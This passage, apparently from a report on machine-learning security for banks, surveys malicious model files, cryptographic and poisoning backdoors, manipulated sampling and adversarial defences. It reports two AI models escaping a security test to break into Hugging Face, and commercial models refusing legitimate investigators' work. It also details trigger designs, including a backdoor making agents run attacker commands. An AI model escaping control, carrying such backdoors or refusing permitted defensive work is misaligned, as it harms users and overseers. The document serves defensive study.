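Sources disagree about how risky the ONNX format is. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists it among the formats that let an attacker inject code, while Kellas and colleagues say attackers could abuse it in specific settings but nobody has observed a real attack. XGBoost's own format omits some training settings, so its maintainers recommend pickle to developers who need to keep them. A credit model built with XGBoost may therefore arrive as a pickle file even though a safer format exists.

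Loading a model can be unsafe even when its file uses a safer format. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in loading methods that developers had promoted as secure, including the "safe mode" of Keras, a neural-network library. Each flaw let a model file run an attacker's code. Their survey also found that describing a method as secure made users trust it more.

Attackers can also put malicious code alongside the weights. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found an AI agent publishing fake models that stole credentials, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The malware ran if the user had allowed the model's accompanying code to run. One fake model contained no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. The site removed all 13 repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) the same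 day, and JFrog found no real victims.

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models in GGUF, a data-only format for language models. Loading the models did not run the malware. In the main campaign, the attackers later changed a text template inside the file so that the model would give users a command that unpacked the malware. Users had downloaded the five models 2,428 times, but a download does not show that the malware ran, so the title's word "victims" is too strong.

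### What scanners miss and what they wrongly flag

Pickle is becoming less common in new models. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The second study left out older models, many of which people still download, so comparing the two figures does not show how much overall pickle use fell.

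Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files and warns users about suspicious ones. Most scanners look for the names of risky functions, but harmless models sometimes use the same functions. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, one of the site's scanners, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Hugging Face had labelled these 706 files unsafe or had no scan result for them, so the rate could be lower for ordinary models. All 21 files labelled unsafe were harmless. Staff who see many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

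Another scanner, ModelScan, could not read about 30% of the files. It also missed every example of a new attack the researchers had discovered, which uses an obscure pickle feature to disguise the function it calls.

A restricted loader refuses any function that is not on an approved list. PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library, now does this by default, but Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of a sample of popular pickle-only repositories contained a model it would refuse. Developers sometimes respond by turning the protection off. PickleBall, the researchers' alternative, analyses the source code of the library that made the model to determine which functions a harmless model needs. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test but also refused a fifth of the harmless ones.

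The DITTO scanner traces what a file's instructions would do without running the dangerous ones, then assesses each risky function in context. It caught all 92 malicious models in a benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. The same researchers built the scanner and the benchmark, and attackers have not yet had time to adapt. A bank can avoid most of the problem by refusing outside pickle files and converting any it needs on an isolated computer.

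### A loan model with a hidden rule

None of these tools helps if the danger is in the model's weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train its loan model. The company returns an accurate model with a backdoor, then sells a "profile-cleaning" service, telling customers which small details to change in an application to get it approved.

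Suppose the toy lender hires such a supplier, and the lender's form also includes a loan amount to the cent. The supplier could add a rule that approves any application for an amount ending in 37 cents. If the cents were evenly spread, one application in 100 would meet the rule by chance, and a test on a few thousand old applications would probably turn up some odd approvals. If the rule instead required 12 specific digits across several fields, one application in a trillion would meet it by chance. A test on a million applications would have about a one-in-a-million chance of triggering it.

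This simple backdoor has two weaknesses for the supplier. Anyone who can read the model's code could find the rule, and a customer who bought the digits could pass them on.

### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues replace the fixed digits with a digital signature, the method software publishers use to prove that a file came from them. The signer uses a secret key to calculate a signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The supplier adds this check to an otherwise normal model, which tests whether the fine digits of some fields are a valid signature of the rest of the application. If they are, the model gives the answer the supplier wants, and otherwise it gives its normal answer.

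Every customer needs different digits, which only the supplier can calculate. Seeing other customers' digits doesn't help anyone produce new ones.

The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but much of modern cryptography depends on it. "Undetectable" also has an exact meaning. Let T be any efficient test that examines a model and answers yes or no. A backdoor is undetectable if

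|P(T says yes to an honest model) − P(T says yes to a backdoored model)|

is negligible for every such T. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, which excludes trying every possible key. For black-box undetectability, T may only send queries. For white-box undetectability, T also sees the weights.

The signature backdoor is black-box undetectable. To expose it by querying the model, the bank would need a loan application on which the honest and backdoored models disagree, and it could not find one without forging a signature. The bank could measure accuracy on a million past loans, or search for small changes that flip decisions, and still not know whether the backdoor exists. Further training may not remove it either, because the researchers proved that a supplier can rewrite any neural network so that standard training leaves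 the network unchanged.

Someone who reads the model's code might still notice the signature check, even though they could not trigger it. The second result rules out even that for some models, including one built from random features:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

Here x is the application and h(x) is the decision. The supplier draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest supplier runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the gᵢ, drawing them with a hidden pattern. Adding a secret vector k to any application then shifts the value inside each cosine's brackets by about a half, which reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore the decision.

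Telling these numbers from honestly generated ones would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. But this backdoor is easier to copy because the same k works for every application.

The theorem shows that such backdoors can exist, not that suppliers plant them. A signature is usually hundreds of bits long, but a short loan form has few digits that an applicant could change without attracting attention. A long transaction history or a document has much more room. The white-box result covers two types of simple neural network, not boosted trees. A boosted model delivered as a plain list of a few hundred small trees probably has no room for a signature check, although a fixed-digit rule could still fit.

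*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that an attacker who can only poison labelled training examples cannot hide a backdoor cryptographically. If training on those examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the process and reconstruct the trigger. To hide a backdoor cryptographically, an attacker must therefore control something else, such as the weights or the random numbers, as a supplier does. The defender still needs examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, which a bank would rarely have before an attack.

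### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank could disrupt the digit-based backdoors by rounding incomes and loan amounts before scoring them. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a similar defence, which adds random noise to an application several times and averages the model's answers. It works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, and a supplier who knows the noise level can design a trigger that still works.

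Two of the same researchers later helped develop a defence that does not depend on the trigger's size. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare it to washing hands, which removes germs without anyone having to find them. The bank queries the model on random, ordinary-looking records and calculates the answer for the suspicious application from the results, without ever submitting the application itself.

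In the toy lender example, suppose the declined applicant's record contains a trigger that makes the supplier's model return −2 instead of the 1.5 an untampered model would return. The lender picks records A and B at random, then chooses C so that A + B − C equals the applicant's record.

| Record | Income | Utilisation | Late payments | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 |
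| C | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A + B − C | 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.5 |

Because the formula is linear, combining the three scores in the same way as the records gives the untampered score of 1.5. The supplier cannot predict which records the lender will pick, and cannot corrupt the scores for a large share of records without making the model visibly inaccurate. Repeating the calculation with other records reduces the effect of any corrupted scores.

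The method works only if the true relationship between applications and outcomes is close to a linear or polynomial formula. Another version covers some yes-or-no rules, including shallow decision trees. These are assumptions about borrowers, so the bank can make them without trusting the supplier. But if default follows a nearly linear formula, a bank with its own loan records could fit a logistic regression without the supplier. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day protect real models.

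A bank could also demand proof that the supplier ran the agreed training program. To block the random-features backdoor, the bank would have to supply the random numbers itself or get proof that the supplier generated them at random. This approach suits a supplier that only rents out computing power, but not one the bank hired for its expertise in designing the model.

### Poisoned training text

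Language models learn from large amounts of public web text, so an outsider can try to plant a backdoor without access to the developer. This differs from poisoning the records a bank uses to retrain its own models. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to attack.

A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, about 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to succeed, but 100 were not. This held even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.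 For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The backdoor made the models produce gibberish when the input contained a trigger phrase, and they wrote normally otherwise. In a bank's assistant, this would be a nuisance but would not let an attacker steal money. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they poisoned that later training so that an existing 8-billion-parameter model would comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

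Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour through the whole training process. They planted a backdoor that made an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer, then trained the models further on clean data. The table shows how often the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | Trigger that occurs in ordinary requests | Rare trigger that the attacker must insert |
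|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a bank's usual evaluation would not have exposed them. But the poison made up 0.1% of the training text, or roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts in one 4-billion-parameter model. The two studies together therefore do not show that 250 documents can make a bank's agent run malicious commands.

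It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one named entity over another in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Later training removed more of the preference from larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and the two largest kept less than 15%. A general preference may be easier to train away than a response to a specific trigger, which would explain why these results differ from Hu and colleagues'. None of the three studies trained a model of more than 13 billion parameters from scratch, and the strongest commercial models are far larger.

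Hu and colleagues doubt that filters can reliably remove poison from web text, because their poisoned documents read like ordinary ones. They consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before it carries them out. For payments, this is the kind of fixed check that stopped forbidden transfers in *APort Vault*.

### Altered inference software

A model with unmodified weights can still produce manipulated text if someone alters the inference software that runs it. To generate text, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a step called sampling then picks one. In *Invisible Manipulation Channels in AI-Assisted Financial Advisory*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) altered this step to choose favourable words slightly more often, but only where the model's probabilities already made them plausible.

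They asked a 7-billion-parameter model for credit assessments and investment recommendations, using 50 prompts for each. Favourable words rose from 1.2% to 2.2% of the text in the credit assessments, and from 1.3% to 2.5% in the investment recommendations. Six automated checks of the output found nothing wrong. The text also kept its watermark, a statistical pattern that identifies it as AI-written, so a valid watermark does not rule out manipulation.

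The study counted words and did not measure whether any credit rating or recommendation changed. A report could use "stable" more often and still reach the same conclusion.

Yao and colleagues argue that output checks would need impractically large samples to detect the manipulation. That seems too pessimistic for an auditor who knows which words to count and has an untampered copy of the software. At the measured rates, 50 credit assessments of 500 tokens each would contain about 550 favourable words instead of 300. A bank that hosts its own model can make this comparison by running the same prompts through a separately installed copy of the software. Detection would be much harder for an auditor with neither the word list nor an untampered copy.

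The researchers recommend auditing the companies that supply inference software. They also recommend running the sampling step in a protected part of the processor that accepts only approved code, using random numbers from a quantum device. The random numbers alone cut the manipulation by only about 35%, because the altered code could still run, so the protected hardware seems more important.

### Why banks use open-weight models

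Despite these risks, a bank has good reasons to run an open-weight model on its own computers. Customers' data can stay inside the bank, which prevents intermediaries from saving conversations or forwarding them to other AI companies. The bank pays for hardware and staff instead of a fee for each query, which can be cheaper for a heavily used assistant but wasteful for one that sits idle. The bank also decides when to change models, so a vendor cannot withdraw or alter the model behind a system the bank has already tested.

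Independence from commercial AI providers can also matter in an emergency. *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers* (Crosman, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped a security test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems, though the incident did not directly affect the financial industry. *Banks Bet on Open AI After OpenAI's Own Hack* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's investigators because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The investigators finished the work by running GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own hardware. Capital One has since joined an industry alliance that develops open-source AI security tools.

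A bank that hosts its own model has to check the model file, patch the inference software and watch for misuse, all of which a vendor would otherwise do. Yao and colleagues note that large banks often run open models on third-party inference software, which they install through the same package managers that distributed the hijacked version of LiteLLM. A bank that uses a cloud service cannot inspect the inference software.

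Attackers can also download the same open-weight model and practise attacks on it without sending the bank any queries. Fine-tuning (further training on the bank's own data) changes the bank's version, but attacks developed on the original may still work on it. The bank cannot search the weights for every possible backdoor, so it should give a self-hosted agent the same narrow permissions as one from a vendor.

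A bank that hosts a downloaded model itself still depends on whoever trained the model and on the site that distributes it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, notes that the chipmaker Nvidia has bought Hugging Face, so a bank that runs downloaded models on Nvidia's chips may now depend on one company for both the chips and the distribution site.

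## Training and testing against a simulated attacker

A bank can prepare its own models for altered inputs by simulating an attacker, which is called adversarial modelling. It first has to write down what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what the attack would cost. It can then use the simulated attacker to test a finished model or train a new one.

The toy lender might describe its attacker as an applicant who will default but wants approval. This applicant knows the formula, can change the declared income but not the credit bureau's record, and can add at most 0.6 before someone asks for payslips. A lender that never asks for payslips would need a much larger limit.

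### The formula behind adversarial training

Ordinary training chooses the weights that give the lowest average loss on past records. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, chooses the weights that give the lowest average loss after the attacker has acted:

min_θ E[ max_{x′ ∈ A(x)} J(θ, x′, y) ]

θ stands for the model's weights, y is the correct answer, and A(x) is the set of records the attacker can reach from x, including x itself. The inner step (max) keeps the weights fixed and searches A(x) for the record with the highest loss, often with PGD. The outer step (min) adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those records. Training alternates between the two, so the simulated attacker responds to each new version of the model.

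For the toy lender, the inner step adds 0.6 to the income of every applicant who will default, which lowers z by 0.3. A defaulter whose z was 0.2 would then get a loan. The outer step could raise the formula's constant by 0.3 to cancel the change, but this would also make honest applicants look riskier. Or it could reduce the weight on income so that lies matter less, but the model would then make less use of true incomes too.

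If the inner search misses the most damaging record, training prepares the model for a weaker attacker than the real one. Boosted trees need a different search from PGD.

### Training on one attack and testing on another

Tests of adversarial training often use the same attack that the model was trained on, as FraudBench did. In their September 2026 study, Niewzwaag and colleagues also tested each model against attacks not used in its training. The models were a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer (the type of network behind language models, here adapted to tables). The attacks could change only fields that the researchers thought an applicant could influence.

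The four attacks were FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and salt-and-pepper noise. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, with no fixed limit on its size. Salt-and-pepper noise sets some fields to their lowest or highest values. For each defence, 80% of the training records were unaltered and 20% came from one attack or a mixture of all four.

The table shows the transformer's ROC AUC, the chance that it rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Random guessing would score 0.5.

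| Training data | No attack | FGSM or PGD | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| With FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| With PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| With DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| With salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| With all four | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Training on FGSM protected the transformer against PGD and partly against DeepFool, but not against salt-and-pepper noise. This weakness is less of a concern for fraud, because the noise made the models predict more defaults, which an applicant would not want. The noise resembles data-entry errors more than an attack, and a lender can catch many such errors by checking for implausible values.

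Mixed training gave the transformer the best or nearly the best score in every column. The simpler models gained less. The neural network scored 0.912 under FGSM after mixed training, compared with 0.952 after training on FGSM alone. Mixed training did not help the logistic regression against salt-and-pepper noise.

The highest scores in the table are suspicious. After FGSM training, the transformer scored higher on manipulated applications (0.980) than on honest ones (0.901), although an attack should make the task harder. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attack shifts the fields by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. The share of good borrowers approved was also the same with and without the attack, so the attack seems to have altered only the defaulters' records, which would mean that the shift itself identified them.

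The FGSM-trained transformer caught 94.4% of defaulters when the attack had altered their applications but only 68.4% when it had not, so a defaulter would do better to submit an unaltered application. The logistic regression showed the same pattern, at 86.8% and 71.0%. Because its slopes are constant, an FGSM attack calculated against the newly trained version could only have made defaulters look safer, yet it caught more of them. The alterations were therefore almost certainly calculated against a different version of the model, probably the one before adversarial training. This means the scores don't measure resistance to an attacker who studies the new model.

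The DeepFool results are more believable, though the same doubt applies. DeepFool cut the share of defaulters caught by the ordinary transformer from 75.9% to 50.5%. After mixed training, the transformer caught 75.6% under DeepFool and 75.0% without an attack, so the attack no longer reduced the share caught.

The researchers found little loss of performance on unaltered data, and the transformer's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.6% after FGSM training. But the share of defaulters it caught fell from 75.9% to 68.4%. On a test set of about 62,600 loans, the retrained model would approve roughly 900 more defaulters and refuse about 2,300 fewer good borrowers. Because the ROC AUC hardly changed, a lender could probably undo most of this shift by refusing applicants at a lower predicted risk. Mixed training had a much smaller effect on the transformer, which still caught 75.0% of defaulters.

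A similar pattern appeared in loans from Prosper, another US peer-to-peer lender, although the models predicted defaults less well there. Niewzwaag and colleagues did not test boosted trees, so banks that use them for credit scoring can't assume those models would respond the same way.

### Thefts that enter the training data

A fraudulent transfer that passes unnoticed can also affect the next version of a fraud model, because the bank stores it as a legitimate example. Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, simulated this at the Politecnico di Milano with real transfers from an Italian bank and mostly synthetic frauds. The attack begins like the one by Carminati and colleagues, with a criminal who uses a surrogate to choose ordinary-looking transfers from hijacked accounts, here 30 of them. It then adds a poisoning stage:

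1. If the bank's detector accepts a transfer, the criminal gets the money and the transfer enters the training data, labelled as legitimate.
2. The bank retrains its detector after one or two weeks.
3. The criminal tries larger amounts, and the cycle repeats.

The attacker does not need access to the training data, because the bank itself adds the poisoned records. Lunghi and colleagues had doubted such attacks because attackers lack that access. When the attacker did not fully know the detector, the poisoned records made up only about 0.01% to 0.02% of all transactions.

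The table shows the average amount stolen, in thousands of euros, over two months with fortnightly retraining. The white-box attacker also knew about any defence.

| Detector | Black-box, no defence | Black-box, defence | White-box, no defence | White-box, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 187 | 1 | 424 | 102 |
| Random forest | 55 | 4 | 294 | 89 |
| Support vector machine (a linear model) | 291 | 25 | 920 | 247 |
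| Logistic regression | 256 | 63 | 673 | 295 |
| Neural network | 267 | 114 | 502 | 326 |
| Active learning | 53 | 49 | 274 | 207 |

It is unclear how much of the theft depended on poisoning. The simulated criminal tried to steal more each time anyway. The detectors also compare each transfer with the customer's past legitimate transfers, so one undetected theft makes the next look more normal even if nobody retrains the model. None of the study's four experiments tested the detectors without retraining. Weekly and fortnightly retraining usually gave similar results. The clearest exception was the neural network under white-box attack, where weekly retraining nearly doubled some losses.

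The defence is a form of adversarial training that works with any type of model. The bank takes random legitimate transfers, keeps their amounts and times, and changes details such as the recipient's account and the internet connection. This is meant to imitate a criminal who copies a customer's habits but still has to send the money to a new account. The bank then runs these artificial frauds through its current detector and adds the ones the detector misses to the training data, labelled as fraud.

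This stopped most thefts at the first attempt, before any poisoning could begin. It worked less well once a transfer had got through. Against the support vector machine, the weekly growth in theft was sometimes faster with the defence than without it, although the total stolen was much lower. The active-learning detector, which combines a random forest with a search for unusual transfers, gained little from the defence. In one test its losses rose by 32%, which the paper's introduction wrongly presents as a decrease.

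The defence also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. A bank that wrongly flagged 5,000 of every 100,000 honest transfers would wrongly flag about 5,700 to 9,100 with the defence. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much each alert costs to investigate, which the study did not measure.

Paladini and colleagues also tried standard adversarial training with FGSM on the neural network. Black-box thefts rose by 13% on average, whereas training on the artificial frauds cut them by 57%. FGSM changes aggregated features directly, which a criminal cannot do. This is strong evidence for modelling what a fraudster can actually do before choosing an attack to train on. Searching the training data for unusual records did not help consistently either, because the criminal had designed the transfers to look ordinary.

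The attacker's surrogate model and the bank's detector used data from the same bank, which probably made the black-box attack easier than it would be for most criminals. The bank's defence also assumed that its training data were clean at the start.

### A game between lender and applicants

Adversarial training usually lets the attacker change an input by up to a fixed amount. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) instead assumes that people change their records only when the benefit exceeds the cost. In its two-move game, the lender publishes a rule, and each applicant then decides whether to change their record. The lender wants its decisions to be right for the original records. An applicant's payoff is 1 for approval and −1 for refusal, minus the cost of any change, so changing a record to turn a refusal into an approval is worthwhile if it costs less than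 2.

Suppose four applicants have the same credit-bureau record as the toy applicant, and those who truly earn more than 6 will repay. Declaring an extra 1 of income lowers an applicant's payoff by 1, because of the effort and the risk of getting caught. The table shows what happens if everyone acts in their own interest.

| True income | Will repay? | Approve above 6 | Approve above 8 | Approve above 10 |
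|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| 5 | No | Approved after inflating income | Refused | Refused |
| 7 | Yes | Approved | Approved after inflating income | Refused |
| 9 | Yes | Approved | Approved | Approved after inflating income |

A cut-off of 8 gives the right decision for all four applicants. It is 2 above the true cut-off, the most anyone would inflate their income, so it deters the applicant who earns 5 without stopping the one who earns 7. A cut-off of 10 prevents no more bad loans and turns away a good borrower.

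But a cut-off of 8 works only if the applicant who earns 7 is willing to lie. If that person declares their true income, the lender avoids one bad loan but refuses someone who would have repaid, so the stricter rule is no more accurate than the original.

Hardt and colleagues proved that a shifted cut-off like this is the best possible rule when costs are "separable", meaning that they have the form

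c(x, x′) = max(0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x))

In the example, c₁ and c₂ both equal the income figure, so raising it from 5 to 6 costs 1 and lowering it costs nothing. For costs of this form, a lender can efficiently find a nearly optimal cut-off from past data.

### Who pays for a stricter rule

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure the effect on good borrowers. Their "social burden" is the average cost that people who will repay would have to pay to get approved:

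B(f) = E[ lowest cost of approval under rule f | will repay ]

In the example, the burden is 0 with a cut-off of 6, 0.5 with a cut-off of 8 and 2 with a cut-off of 10. The paper proves that, for a broad class of costs, a lender that adjusts its ordinary rule to account for gaming can't make it more accurate without increasing this burden.

The burden can also fall unequally. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. If raising a score by a point is equally hard for everyone, raising the cut-off therefore widens the gap between the two groups' burdens. The gap grows even faster if Black borrowers find it harder to raise their scores, for instance because lower wages leave them less money to pay off debt. The scores and repayment records are real, but Milli and colleagues assumed how hard it is to raise a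 score and did not observe anyone gaming one.

Checking applications can reduce this conflict. If payslip checks raised the cost of each 1 of overstated income from 1 to 4, nobody would overstate their income by 0.5 or more. The toy lender could then lower its cut-off from 8 to 6.5, and the honest applicant who earns 7 would get the loan.

### When the assumed costs are wrong

All these results assume that the lender knows what each change costs and that applicants know the rule and respond to it perfectly. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs are implausible because they imply that, for any two records, changing one to match the other must be costless in at least one direction. If one applicant has a higher income and another has a longer credit history, for example, each would incur a cost to match the other. The paper analyses a wider range of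 costs and allows applicants to want different outcomes.

Hardt and colleagues proved that, with more general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always works. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers local optima, which are rules that no small adjustment improves.

The method can still work when the assumed costs are slightly wrong. Hardt and colleagues tested it on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian website, half of them spam. Even with deliberately wrong costs, it identified spam more accurately than a standard classifier, including when spammers gamed the system only a little. But the wrong costs were random variations on the assumed true ones, so the test does not show how the method would perform for a lender that has misunderstood what applicants can do. The results are also weak evidence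 about credit, where the costs and incentives are different.

Milli and colleagues doubt that people respond perfectly, especially to a new rule. They suggest starting at the ordinary cut-off and raising it gradually as applicants learn. They also discuss rules at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing only its own behaviour. In their model, these include both the strictest cut-off and more lenient ones, which place less burden on good borrowers.

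A gradual approach lets a lender learn from experience, but for some decision-makers even one bad round would do too much harm. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2024) studies how to choose a single rule without knowing the costs, mainly for public policy. Most lenders can revise their rules, but defaults may take months or years to appear, so a lender could approve many bad loans before learning that its estimate was wrong.

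Hardt and colleagues also warn against relying on secrecy, because rules can leak and outsiders can often copy them.

### What supervisors expect

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires measures against poisoned training data and adversarial inputs "where appropriate". It does not explicitly require adversarial testing or adversarial training, although a provider would struggle to show that a credit model resists altered inputs without testing it. Article 55 does explicitly require adversarial testing of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.

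The high-risk category covers most credit scoring of individuals but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so Article 15 does not generally apply to a bank's fraud model. Article 15 also refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties", which clearly includes hackers but may not include an applicant who types a false income into the lender's own form. An amendment postponed these duties for credit scoring until 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

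In the US, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency established the general approach to testing bank models in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). It called for independent validation, continued monitoring, and tests of how a model responds to small changes and extreme values. It did not specifically call for tests against someone who chooses inputs to deceive the model. A bank could follow the guidance by varying each field a little and checking that the output stayed reasonable, without searching for a combination of changes that would reverse a decision.

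## Proving that a model resists limited changes to its inputs

A robustness certificate is a proof that no allowed change to a record would alter the model's decision, including changes that nobody has tried. Testing a sample of changes can't prove this. If a tester tries 10,000 altered versions of a refused loan application and the model refuses them all, it might still approve a version the tester didn't try.

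*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows how much attacks and proofs can differ in estimating the smallest change that flips a boosted model's decision. Every feature was scaled to between 0 and 1. An attack gives an upper bound on the size of that change, because a smaller one may exist. A verifier, the program that searches for a proof, gives a lower bound. On a model that detects web spam, the smallest changes the attack found averaged 0.027. The true average was 0.00076, about 35 times smaller, and the verifier's lower bounds averaged 0.0005.

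Adversarial training gives no proof either. In the tests by Niewzwaag and colleagues, a model trained against one attack could remain vulnerable to another.

### A certificate for the toy lender

Suppose an applicant to the toy lender can raise declared income by at most 1 and lower utilisation by at most 0.3, but cannot change the number of late payments. The income change lowers z by at most 0.5 and the utilisation change by at most 0.6, so z can fall by at most 1.1. The lender can certify a refusal if

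min z(x′) ≥ 0, over all x′ in A(x)

where A(x) is again the set of records that the applicant can reach from x.

The declined applicant from the earlier examples has z = 1.5, so the lowest reachable value is 0.4. This proves that no combination of these changes leads to approval. Another applicant with the same bureau record but an income of 4 has z = 1.0. This applicant can lower z to −0.1 and get the loan by declaring an income of 5 and reducing utilisation to 0.3, so the lender cannot certify that refusal.

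When deciding on an application, the lender sees only the record after any changes, but it can do the same calculation in reverse. If an application arrives with z = −1.5, the original value was at most −0.4, so the lender would have approved it without any changes. If it arrives with z = −0.5, the original could have been as high as 0.6, so the lender has a reason to ask for payslips.

### Why adding up trees is hard

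A single decision tree is also easy to verify. Each leaf covers a box of records, with a lower and an upper limit for every feature, so the verifier only has to check which boxes the applicant can reach. Verification gets harder when a model adds the outputs of several trees. Suppose a model has two trees and declines when the sum of their outputs is 0 or more.

| Declared income | Tree A | Tree B | Total |
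|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 or less | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Above 3.5 | −1 | +1.5 | 0.5 |

An applicant who can declare any income between 3 and 4 always gets a total of 0.5 and is refused. A quick verifier might add the lowest value from each tree, which gives −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. The total never falls below this bound, but the bound is too loose to certify the refusal. The two lowest values can't occur together, since one requires an income above 3.5 and the other an income of 3.5 or less.

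An exact verifier therefore has to track which leaves can occur together. Chen and colleagues link two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a group overlaps, they all share a region, so a set of leaves that are all linked to each other, one from each tree, always matches a possible record. The verifier looks for the set with the lowest total. 100 trees with eight leaves each have 8^100 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Many of these are impossible, but no known method can search the rest quickly for every model.

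Chen and colleagues compromise by solving small groups of trees exactly, then adding the groups' lowest values. Putting trees A and B in the same group gives the correct total of 0.5. On particle-physics data, this took 1.29 seconds per record, compared with 68 minutes for an exact method. The distance it could prove safe averaged 79% of the true distance.

A bank could also train a model that is easier to verify. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) describes a training method that keeps the cut-offs for each feature far enough apart that an allowed change can't cross cut-offs in two different trees. Trees A and B break this rule because they share a cut-off. Ensembles that follow the rule can be verified in polynomial time, and they lost only a little predictive power in tests on public data. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the method to boosted models.

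Each of these certificates covers a single record. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) instead counts the regions of the input space where a small change to chosen features flips the decision.

### Separate limits and shared budgets

Chen and colleagues' method accepts any box of changes, so a bank can fix the credit-bureau fields and give each remaining field its own range. But a box can't represent a budget shared between fields. If an applicant can spend 1,000 in total on changing two fields, a box that allows 1,000 for each includes changes that cost 2,000, which makes certificates harder to obtain than necessary. Allowing only 500 for each leaves out an applicant who spends everything on one field, so the certificate could be false. *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) proved that no set of separate limits matches a shared budget exactly.

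*Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2020) models the attacker as a list of rewriting rules with a budget. Each rule defines how a record can change and how much of the budget the change uses. The attacker can apply the rules in any order until the budget runs out. This is similar to how Kireev and colleagues priced changes to payments and loan applications.

### Exact answers for credit models

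Hossain and colleagues report some of the most useful recent results on credit data, though their aim is the opposite of certification. They train boosted models so that rejected applicants can win approval through a change they can realistically make, which researchers call recourse. A robustness certificate for a refusal proves that no allowed change would reverse it, so no applicant can have both a certificate and recourse for the same set of changes.

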